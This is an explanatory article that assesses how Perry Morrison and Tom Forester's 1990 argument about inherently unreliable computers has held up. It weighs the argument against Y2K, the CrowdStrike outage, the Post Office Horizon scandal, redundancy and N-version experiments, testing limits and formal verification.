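# How Perry Morrison's early warnings about unreliable computers have held up

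## What did Morrison and Forester claim about computers?

Perry Morrison, an Australian academic, wrote about the dangers of relying on computers in the 1980s and early 1990s, when banks, hospitals, telephone companies and armed forces were using them for more and more of their work. In his main work on the subject, he and Tom Forester, of Griffith University in Queensland, argued in 1990 that digital computers are inherently unreliable, that industrial societies were becoming more vulnerable as they grew dependent on them, and that nobody should use them where a failure could kill someone.

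Morrison was then at the University of New England in New South Wales. He soon moved to Singapore, and MIT Press listed him in its publisher's note to *Computer Ethics* as a lecturer in psychology at the National University of Singapore. Forester had already edited two collections on microelectronics and information technology and written a book on the same subjects, *High Tech Society*.

Three texts matter most. Morrison published "An absence of malice: computers and armageddon" in the journal *Prometheus* in 1984. Forester and Morrison published "Computer unreliability and social vulnerability" in *Futures* in June 1990, and a Brazilian management journal printed a Portuguese translation, *A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, in 1991. Their textbook, *Computer Ethics*, also came out in 1990, and a much longer second edition followed in 1994.

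### The inherent-unreliability argument

Plenty of writers before 1990 had argued that a society which leans on a technology suffers when the technology fails. Forester and Morrison took this social vulnerability as their starting point and added a claim about the machine itself. Their abstract gives the whole argument, which runs as follows:

1. Digital computers are prone to total failure, a breakdown that leaves a system unusable, rather than to partial failure, which leaves it working less well.
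2. Computers are so complex that nobody can ever test them thoroughly before use.
3. Institutions have tried to improve reliability and computer scientists have proposed solutions, but as yet none is adequate.
4. So people should not use computers in life-critical applications.

Forester and Morrison call computers "inherently unreliable" because they can fail totally and also cannot be fully tested. They say "inherently" because some of the trouble comes from what a digital computer is, and would remain even with careful suppliers. This differs from the unreliability that a careless supplier can cause in any product, which better management will fix.

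The reasoning behind total failure is easiest to follow in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* (1992), an article Forester wrote alone, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, ran in its newsletter. In it, Forester calls the digital computer a discrete-state device, a machine that moves between separate states, such as 0 and 1, with nothing in between.

As a bearing wears, the shaft runs a little hotter and louder, and a mechanic who notices can replace the bearing well before it seizes. Faults in a computer can be less gradual. A computer might store an altitude of 1,000 feet as the sixteen binary digits 0000001111101000. If a fault flips the last digit, the machine reads 1,001 feet, which is a harmless error. If it flips the first digit instead, the machine reads 33,768 feet. The physical damage is the same size in both cases and gives no indication of how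 large the effect will be. One wrong digit can also turn a program's instruction to add two numbers into an instruction to jump somewhere else, and the program may then suddenly stop.

This shows that a small fault can have a large effect, which is slightly different from the premise that computers fail totally. The fault may stop the computer, or it may leave the computer running but giving wrong answers, which can be worse. In June 1980 American bomber crews went to their aircraft and started their engines because a warning system had reported incoming missiles. Engineers eventually traced the reports to a single failed chip in a communications computer. To show that the link was working, the system constantly sent filler messages in the same form as a real attack message, with a zero in the field for missiles detected. When the chip failed, random numbers appeared in that field. If the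 computer had gone blank instead, the officers would have known it was faulty.

### Why testing falls short

The premise that large programs can't be fully tested rests on arithmetic. A program that makes *n* independent yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ possible paths. Twenty decisions give about a million paths, which a tester running a million tests a second can cover in about a second. Sixty decisions give about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ paths, which would take the same tester roughly 36,500 years. Large programs contain far more than sixty decisions, and their behaviour also depends on their input and the order of events.

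Engineers avoid this problem with physical structures by interpolating. If a bridge holds under ten tonnes, it will almost certainly hold under five, so they don't need to test every weight in between. But a program that handles the inputs 5 and 10 correctly may still fail at 7, because 7 may cause it to run code that nobody has tested.

These claims were not new in 1990. *The Computer Threat to Society* (1976), an article in the popular magazine *Creative Computing*, had already told hobbyists that a program may have millions of possible paths and may still contain bugs after years of successful operation. It also raised the question of what happens when a program used to check another program has an error of its own. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made a similar point to professionals, saying that testing can show that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing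 their absence". Abramson and Pike (2011) used his remark as an epigraph in *When Formal Systems Kill*.

Still, an untestable program can be reliable. Forester and Morrison cited a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of IBM, who examined the faults that turned up in large software products after release and found that about a third were so rare that each would cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can therefore hold many faults that no tester will ever find and still run for years without incident, because its users will hardly ever encounter them either. But testers cannot establish beforehand that a particular program is that reliable. This hardly matters for a payroll program but matters a great deal for a reactor or an aircraft, so the untestability premise supports the advice on life-critical uses much more than it supports a general verdict that computers are unreliable.

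### Weak points in the argument as stated

Engineers who built dependable systems did not accept that a computer must be either fully working or completely failed. Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, criticised an old definition of dependability because it fitted only systems with a single catastrophic failure mode. He also pointed out that highly dependable systems had been in widespread use for more than 25 years. Designers of such systems rely on redundancy, which means duplicating components so that the system keeps working when one fails. Even if a single processor is prone to total failure, a system with several can keep running after losing one. Redundancy protects much less against software mistakes, because identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes.

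The argument also combines a permanent claim with a temporary one. Forester and Morrison described unreliability as inherent and wrote that computers can *never* be thoroughly tested, but they judged the remedies inadequate only "as yet". Much of the dispute over whether they were right depends on that qualification. If somebody later found an adequate remedy, the advice to keep computers away from life-critical uses would lose its support, even though the machines would still move between discrete states and have too many paths to test.

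As summarized in the abstract, the argument goes from "unreliable" to "do not use" without comparing computers with what they replace. Pilots, nurses and mechanical relays also fail, and a computer that sometimes kills may kill less often than they do. If the right test is whether the computer does better than the alternative, the argument is missing a premise.

Writing alone, Forester remarked that human error is the ultimate cause of most failures, which is in tension with the claim that the fault lies in the nature of the machine. The two can be partly reconciled, since every software bug begins as somebody's mistake, and people make such mistakes because the systems have grown too complex for them to hold in mind. But then the unreliability comes from people and machines in combination, and people would still make mistakes without the computer. Whether removing it makes a hospital or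 a cockpit safer depends on which errors it was preventing and which it was adding, and nobody can settle that from the nature of digital devices.

### What was borrowed and what was new

Forester and Morrison presented their claim that computers are inherently unreliable as a break with previous writers, but its parts have clear precedents in earlier work, most of it listed in their paper's bibliography.

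Forester and Morrison's argument most closely resembles that of David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In essays explaining his resignation, Parnas contrasted analogue systems, in which a small change in input produces a small change in output, with discrete-state systems, in which a small change can produce a large one. He added that software has an enormous number of states and little of the repetitive structure that lets engineers test computer hardware piece by piece. Both of Forester and Morrison's technical premises are close to these points. Parnas was arguing against one project, which had to work the first time in a war that nobody could rehearse, whereas Forester and Morrison applied similar reasoning to every use in which lives are at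 stake, including many that engineers can rehearse repeatedly.

Morrison and Forester could have taken the idea that some accidents are "normal" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and whose processes are too fast and tightly linked for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow concluded that societies should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power. The advice on life-critical computing similarly favors doing without what nobody can make safe enough. However, Perrow judged each technology separately, weighing how bad its accidents would be and what the alternatives cost, while the 1990 abstract applies its advice to a single component, the computer, whatever technology it is part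 of.

The computer scientist Alan Borning described the gravest case. In "Computer system reliability and nuclear war", Borning (1987) examined the false alerts and asked whether a computer failure could start a war. His article also makes a ban on such uses harder to defend, because he described nuclear forces as heavily dependent on computers to analyse sensor data, warn of attack and guide missiles. With only minutes of warning, people could not do that work by hand. Keeping computers out of this life-critical use would have meant changing nuclear strategy, which may be a good idea but is a much larger proposal.

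The social half of the argument draws most on work from Sweden, where a government committee on vulnerability, SARK, published reports on the computerised society in 1978 and 1979. The OECD, a group of industrial countries, held a workshop on computer dependency soon afterwards, and the European Commission produced its own study in 1984. Ronni Rosenberg (1980) had connected the two halves of the argument in *Knowledge Without Wisdom*, a master's thesis at MIT. Rosenberg argued that the less anyone can understand a large system, the more its users are forced to trust it.

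Forester and Morrison's paper was new mainly because it combined two existing lines of work. Researchers who studied social vulnerability had mostly treated computer failure as one hazard among others, alongside sabotage and war. Software engineers had explained why programs fail but had said little about whole societies. Forester and Morrison used the engineers' explanation to support the concern about society, and drew a general prohibition from the two. That prohibition is the boldest and least supported part of the paper.

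Specialists were still debating how digital machines fail. In September 1990, three months after the *Futures* paper, RISKS Digest (1990), an online forum on computer dangers, ran contributions on analogue versus digital controls and on "wild failure modes" in analogue systems. Nancy Leveson, a leading researcher on software safety, titled her contribution "Complexity, reliability, and meaningless arguments".

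### The textbook and its reception

*Computer Ethics* presented the argument to students. The first edition had 193 pages and eight chapters, on the computerised society, computer crime, software theft, hacking and viruses, unreliable computers, privacy, artificial intelligence and the workplace. Forester and Morrison (1994) expanded it to 347 pages. According to the book's contents list, the chapter on unreliable computers covers failed information systems, crashes and "banking blunders", then why complex systems are so unreliable, and finally what computer scientists were doing about it. The *Futures* paper follows a similar order.

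Much of their evidence came from the press. The 1990 paper's bibliography lists many newspaper items, including a *New York Times* report of a stray rodent that halted the Nasdaq stock exchange's computers, and many case reports from RISKS and its sister publication *Software Engineering Notes*. Horten (2007) records that the second edition also cited her story for *The Australian* on the London ambulance service, "London Ambulance Tangled in Deaths Row". Such reports show that failures happen and how they can affect people, but not how often computers fail, because newspapers don't count the systems that run without trouble.

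Reviewers liked the cases and mostly did not address the argument. Jim Thomas of Northern Illinois University, who reviewed the first edition for readers interested in hackers and software pirates, thought the book "fun and worth reading" but somewhat misnamed, since much of it concerns the risks of over-reliance on computers rather than ethics. His *Review of Computer Ethics* reserved its criticism for the chapters on his own subject. He wrote that Morrison and Forester had simplified the hacking community, cited studies that attributed hacking to "severe social inadequacy", and grouped hackers with the virus writers whom most hackers despised. It also troubled him that they distinguished so little between kinds of software piracy. About unreliable computers, he said only that Morrison and Forester kept reminding readers of "numerous demonstrable dangers", and he did not ask whether the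 dangers were inherent.

In an endorsement for the second edition, the philosopher Deborah Johnson praised Forester and Morrison for recounting "incident after incident in which things go wrong". Walter Maner, in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, granted that reports by Forester, Morrison and others left little doubt that computer use had led to real catastrophes, but asked whether such reports give a balanced view.

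### Claims that later events can test

- **Growing dependence.** Industrial societies are coming to rely more on computers, and computer failures will do them more harm as a result.
- **Total failure.** When computer systems fail, they tend to stop altogether rather than work less well.
- **Untestability.** Serious faults will keep reaching users, however carefully developers test, because the systems are too complex.
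- **Life-critical uses.** No remedy makes computers reliable enough to trust with lives, so people should keep them out of such uses.
- **AI hype.** Promoters of artificial intelligence promise more than it can deliver, a complaint the authors flagged in the last heading of their AI chapter, "The Limits of Hype".

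## Did society become as vulnerable to computer failure as they warned?

In a speech in Zurich in November 1991, Forester warned of "new social vulnerabilities", but most of the computer failures he listed were local. A squirrel in Connecticut had shut down the Nasdaq share-quotation service for 82 minutes. A saboteur who cut 24 cables in a Sydney tunnel had knocked out 35,000 telephone, fax and shop-till lines, some for 48 hours. In July 2024, by contrast, a single faulty file crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world in little over an hour. Society's dependence on computers has plainly grown, as he and Morrison expected. The harm this does is harder to judge, because some failures spread widely and end quickly, while others ruin a few people and go unnoticed for years.

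### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s often stored a year as two digits, because memory was expensive. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that memory cost about $1 per byte on an IBM machine of the early 1960s, compared with $1 per million bytes in 1999. The programmers expected companies to replace these programs long before 2000, but many companies kept them. A program that works out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting two-digit years gets 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. It may then stop, or it may pass the wrong age to other systems.

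Morrison and Forester do not seem to have predicted the date fault. No title in the bibliography of their 1990 paper concerns it, and Forester's speech, which ranges from pacemakers to sharks biting undersea cables, does not mention it. The fault also does not fit their explanation of unreliable computers very well. Programmers deliberately used two-digit years and understood what would happen, and ordinary testing could find the fault.

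Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner put the figure at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran as high as $500 billion. Many organisations had simply counted their lines of code and allowed a dollar for each.

Very little stopped working on 1 January 2000. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), described hundreds of reported faults, most of which operators quickly corrected. Some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit-card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system worked less well than usual, several places had trouble with their 911 emergency lines, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. The true number of faults was certainly higher, since companies had no reason to publicise what they had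 already fixed. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Australia, officially reported no incidents, even though news services had reported many there. According to Deseret News, Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment.

People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming. The committee judged the spending necessary, as did Representative Stephen Horn, who led a similar inquiry in the House. Computerworld reported in *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that Horn cited private companies' spending as independent proof, since their boards would never have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But the boards had heard the same forecasts as the government, and securities regulators were taking action against brokers who failed to report how ready they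 were. The companies' spending shows that they were worried but doesn't prove that the danger was real.

Looking at countries that spent little comes closer to testing whether heavy Y2K spending was necessary. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per head than the United States and had no major disruption. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national repair efforts with money from the World Bank, compared 50 countries using an index that adjusted spending for the number of automated systems in each. Sweden scored $318 and Bulgaria $2. If Sweden had needed to spend that much to avoid serious trouble, Bulgaria should have had many serious problems.

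However, a country that spent almost nothing benefited partly from other countries' work, so its good result does not show what would have happened if nobody had spent anything. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools later cut that to a few cents, and late starters learned from early ones which kinds of equipment were safe to ignore. Multinational companies repaired their own plants in countries whose governments had done little. Some organisations also wound their clocks back, which only postponed the problem, or switched to manual operation over the New Year.

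Society's vulnerability to the Y2K bug probably varied by type of system. Fears of power cuts and dead telephones rested largely on chips embedded in equipment. In late 1998 forecasters expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests a year later pointed to 0.001%. Even a chip that got the date wrong often just produced a wrong entry in a management report. Payroll, billing and banking programs were more vulnerable because they constantly calculate with dates, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center thought many would have stopped completely without repairs. Its staff had an interest in believing their work was worthwhile, but their reasoning about these programs is hard to fault because programmers could see the mistake in the code. The repairs probably did prevent a great deal of financial disruption, while the forecasts of blackouts were exaggerated. It is still unclear how much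 of the money was wasted. Slate noted in 2009 that nobody had looked into it since the Senate committee closed.

Y2K gives Forester and Morrison some support on dependence. Many organisations listed all their computer systems for the first time, and some discovered that they relied on far more of them than they had thought. Y2K gives much less support to the idea that dependent societies are helpless. Engineers knew what to look for and when they had to finish, and they met the deadline.

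### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 came without warning. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can start before an attacker's software does. A crash in the kernel stops the whole machine, whereas a crash in an ordinary program closes only that program.

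CrowdStrike also sends Falcon frequent small files that describe new kinds of attack, so that customers needn't wait for a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through these steps:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20.
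2. The tests, and the first rules sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read that field.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed a real value there. The program that checked new rules approved it, because it also assumed 21 inputs.
4. Falcon looked for the 21st value, read past the end of the list into memory it could not use, and crashed Windows.

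The file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Someone had to get to each one and repair it by hand, which took some organisations days.

The crashes fit the claim that computers tend to fail totally. They are poor evidence that software is too complex to test, because one test with an actual value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to customers everywhere at once. It now releases such files in stages, so a bad file should crash a few machines before it can reach the rest.

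Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the outage's direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. A quarter of them lost money, including all six airlines on the list, which lost an average of $143 million each. In comparison, 130 manufacturers lost $36 million in total. Parametrix sells insurance against outages and published its figures five days after the CrowdStrike outage, so they are rough. Insurers were likely to pay for only 10% to 20% of the loss, and Gorelick (2024) reported that two other insurance-industry firms also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

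The measurements for hospitals are better. Tully, Rao and colleagues had already been scanning American hospital networks for signs of ransomware, so they could compare the outage with earlier data. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were used directly in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Among disruptions whose length could be measured, 58.1% ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48. The network scans could show that a service had stopped responding, but not whether staff had found a way around the problem or whether any patient was harmed.

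Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Their failure still did a lot of damage because many of the organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

Organisations that share a supplier are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose six airlines each use a different security product, and each product has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on any given day. If the crashes are independent, the chance of all six airlines going down on the same day is one in 10¹⁸, which is effectively zero. If all six use the same product, the chance is one in 1,000. Each airline can still expect the same number of failures, but they now happen on the same days, when no other airline can take the stranded passengers. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault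 disables several supposedly separate organisations at once. An airline can easily overlook the danger because it arises from what other airlines buy.

### Emergency calls and cloud outages

Some narrower failures have been deadlier. In September 2025 Optus, one of Australia's largest telephone companies, upgraded a firewall, and for about 13 hours hundreds of calls to the emergency number, 000, failed across South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Officials linked several deaths to the failed calls. Optus took hours to notice because ordinary calls still worked. Its masts were also still on the air, so customers' phones did not switch to a rival network for emergency calls, as they are meant to when their own network disappears. Forester thought analogue devices had an advantage over computers because they could be partly down and still partly usable, but in this case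 a partial failure was more dangerous than a complete one would have been.

Failures at cloud companies spread more widely. In late 2025 three of these companies had large outages within a month: Amazon Web Services on 20 October, Microsoft's Azure on 29 October and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, on 18 November. Each outage took down services at many other organisations, so each was a common-mode failure. Nothing suggests that one outage caused another, since each company blamed faults in its own systems. Cloudflare's outage was the most like CrowdStrike's, because in both cases a file meant to protect customers took down their services. By Cloudflare's account, its file, which helps it tell bots from human visitors, had grown too large for the software that read it.

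### Horizon and the infallible machine

Forester also complained that people put too much faith in "these supposedly-infallible machines". A later case at the British Post Office was worse than any example in his speech, and the computer system involved kept running.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, which created a false shortfall of £24,000.

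The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up such shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. Some went to prison. In 2025 the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

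The law in England and Wales had recently changed, making these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts returned to a common-law presumption that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Defendants could challenge the presumption in principle, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs that might have helped, and subpostmasters had little idea what to ask for.

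In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, but Parliament had still not replaced it by the end of that year.

Blind faith explains only part of this. Some staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about bugs that defendants never heard of, so not everyone who vouched for Horizon did so out of blind faith. But the concealment could hardly have worked for so long if courts had been less willing to believe a computer over people with no history of dishonesty. Forester was right on that point, and the trouble was worse than he suggested. He worried mainly about people relying on machines that might break down, but Horizon harmed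 subpostmasters by continuing to run with errors in its accounts, and they would have been much better off if it had stopped working.

### What the warning left out

In 1996, Brian Martin, who taught science and technology studies at the University of Wollongong, defined a system's vulnerability as the chance that a specified change in its surroundings will stop it from serving its purpose. He distinguished this from risk, the danger a system poses to the public when it breaks down or operates normally. Most of what worried Forester and Morrison would count as risk under his definitions, because they traced the danger to faults in the computer itself.

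Like them, Martin thought industrial societies were becoming more dependent on computers. His examples of threats were sabotage and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, and he didn't foresee that a security company's own update could be one. Still, his definition fits the CrowdStrike outage better than theirs. An airline could have tested all its own programs perfectly and still had an outage, because the faulty file was a change in its surroundings.

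Martin also had a remedy in mind, remarking that a water supply is more resilient if no single dam provides a large share of the water. Kearton and Martin (1989), in *Technological Vulnerability*, had applied the same reasoning to Australian steel, noting that an attacker could disable three large plants much more easily than 30 small ones. They recommended decentralising production and keeping several ways of doing the same job, and complained that nobody raised the matter when companies planned new plants, because no group had an immediate interest in it. Security software has much the same problem, since each airline chooses its own supplier and none is responsible for the industry's mix of suppliers.

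Forester and Morrison had the material to make this point. Their bibliography includes a study of a cable fire at a Tokyo telephone office, and the cut cables in Sydney put hundreds of businesses out of action because the cables all ran through one tunnel. But Forester used the Sydney case as an example of sabotage. The two reasons for unreliability in the 1990 abstract are both properties of the computer, and neither would lead a reader to expect that a few cloud and security companies might become the weak point.

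Spreading the work among more suppliers has drawbacks. A security company with many customers sees more attacks and can learn from them faster. An organisation that runs several products also has several sets of bugs to deal with. Large cloud companies may also help with recovery. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover from the CrowdStrike outage than those using cloud-based systems.

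Martin's most contentious idea was that some powerful groups benefit from vulnerability. He argued that armed forces help to create the threats that justify their budgets. Security companies would have no business without hackers, but CrowdStrike gained nothing from crashing its customers' machines. Its case is closer to Martin's example of car makers, who profit from driving and not from road accidents. He expected people to agree fairly easily that such hazards should be reduced and to argue mainly about the trade-offs. Staged releases involve such a trade-off, since they make a bad file less dangerous but delay protection for the customers who receive updates last.

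The quick recovery from the CrowdStrike outage weakens the gloomier side of the warning. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, which is within the normal week-to-week variation. The six airlines lost about 0.5% of their annual revenue. Tully and colleagues, who documented the damage to hospitals, also credited digital systems with improving the quality and efficiency of care. Airlines and hospitals get those benefits every day, which may well outweigh a bad day every few years. The trade-off looks much worse for people who needed an ambulance during the Optus outage or went to prison because of Horizon, since they had no quick recovery.

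## Are computers too unreliable to be trusted with lives?

Almost nobody followed Forester and Morrison's advice to keep computers out of life-critical uses. The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital flight controls, had already entered service in 1988, and computers now also brake cars, control radiation machines and help shut down reactors. Forester and Morrison gave this advice because they believed that computers fail totally and that nobody can test them thoroughly. Engineers have largely dealt with total failure where hardware causes it. Testing is harder, because nobody can run a program long enough to show that it is safe enough for an airliner.

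### Voting among three computers

A designer who expects computers to fail can run three of them on the same task and use whichever answer at least two agree on. If each computer fails independently with probability p = 0.0001 in a given hour, any particular pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the chance that at least two computers fail in the same hour is about 3p², or 0.00000003. The system therefore fails about once in 33 million hours, compared with about once in 10,000 hours for each computer.

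Engineers were designing flight computers this way well before 1990. SRI International, a research institute, built an experimental one called SIFT for NASA. *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984) reports a design goal of less than one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single computer could not come close to meeting that goal, because it needed several hundred chips and even a good chip failed about once in ten million hours. SIFT therefore ran critical tasks on several computers, compared their results and stopped using any that proved faulty. Five computers with simple majority voting can survive the loss of two, or of three if the system removes each faulty computer as it appears.

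So the total-failure premise may be true of one processor but not of a system that contains several. The extra machinery creates its own problems, as Perrow would have expected. Goldberg and colleagues had considerable difficulty designing and debugging the parts that kept SIFT's computers communicating and synchronized.

The calculation also assumes that the computers fail independently, but a bug in a program that all three share makes them all give the same wrong answer. If 1% of each computer's failures affect all three at once, the system fails about once in a million hours instead of once in 33 million. Goldberg and colleagues stated that SIFT's design did not protect against incorrect flight-control programs.

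Pu (1990), in *Re: Why machines crash*, quoted a census by Jim Gray of Tandem, which sold fault-tolerant computers to banks and stock exchanges. Gray found that software caused 62% of the outages customers reported in 1989, a dramatic change from 1985. Once a system can survive broken hardware, most of the remaining failures come from its programs.

### Programs that fail together

Separate teams could each write their own version of the program, in the hope of making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that hope. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and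 compared their answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lay on a line, for example, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

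Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The result has held up. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same mistake of confusing two kinds of circle.

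Voting still helped in their experiment, though less than the raw averages suggest. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, which would have been about 173 without it. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, similarly found that, across 224 programming problems, voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

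### How long a test would have to run

Forester and Morrison's case against testing relied on the number of paths through a program. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a stronger case that doesn't depend on the paths. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993), they treated the program as a black box and asked how long someone would have to observe it to measure its reliability.

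If a program fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, a common target for the most critical aircraft systems. The test must be long enough that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

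If λ is one failure in a billion hours, T is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines would need 34 years, and a single failure would spoil the result. One machine needs only about three and a half years to show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours. That rate is roughly the lowest that testing can show, according to the software researcher Jonathan Bowen in Times Higher Education's *Accidents waiting to happen* (1995).

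Voting doesn't solve the problem, because testers would also have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli gave the example of a shared failure that occurs once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see that failure, and could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. All the versions also share a specification, and in RISKS Digest (1991) the software engineer Martyn Thomas asked how anyone could be sure that it was right to within one chance in a billion.

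This is the best support for the untestability premise, and nobody has refuted it. But like the argument from paths, it limits only what people can know before a program enters service.

### What the standards ask for

Regulators have responded by controlling how companies write software, since they can't measure how often it will fail. The main standards for safety-critical software classify it by the harm it could do and require more work as that harm increases. DO-178C covers airborne software and has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. IEC 61508 covers industrial control systems and has four levels. IEC 62304 covers medical devices and has three classes, with the strictest for software that could contribute to a death or serious injury.

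At level A of DO-178C, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and someone other than the author must check much of the work. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, but developers can usually meet this rule with about 11 well-chosen tests, which makes testing practical but leaves most combinations untested.

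Meeting DO-178C therefore does not establish a failure rate, and under its guidance, engineers should not assign one to software based on its level. People who trust certified software are relying on the experience that careful teams make fewer dangerous mistakes. There is some evidence for this in the Space Shuttle's flight software, which Leveson (2019) discusses in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. The software was complex for its time and had extraordinarily few errors in flight. Leveson, who has spent decades warning about software, takes it as proof that the unreliability of most software is not technically necessary, which contradicts the argument that unreliability is inherent.

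### What a proof can show

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input, rather than testing inputs one at a time, and a computer checks the proof. The leading example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its developers proved functionally correct in 2009. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C code. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including reading past the end of a list, the kind of mistake that crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers.

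Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most projects. According to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to the proof language F*, this changed in late 2025, when AI agents became able to write long proofs themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a machine runs. A month later, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Forester and Morrison judged the remedies inadequate "as yet", but for bugs of this kind they are becoming adequate.

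A proof still covers only what its specification covers. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (July 2026) described 77,700 lines of security software that an AI agent had written and largely proved, at a small fraction of the usual cost. The proofs missed several critical defects. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the difficult part is deciding what to prove.

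Proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, finished proving that the kernel keeps applications isolated from one another on a common type of Arm processor. The result holds only if the hardware behaves as assumed. Researchers are moving such assumptions to lower levels of the hardware. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify a small kernel against a model of the computer that includes interrupts and power failures.

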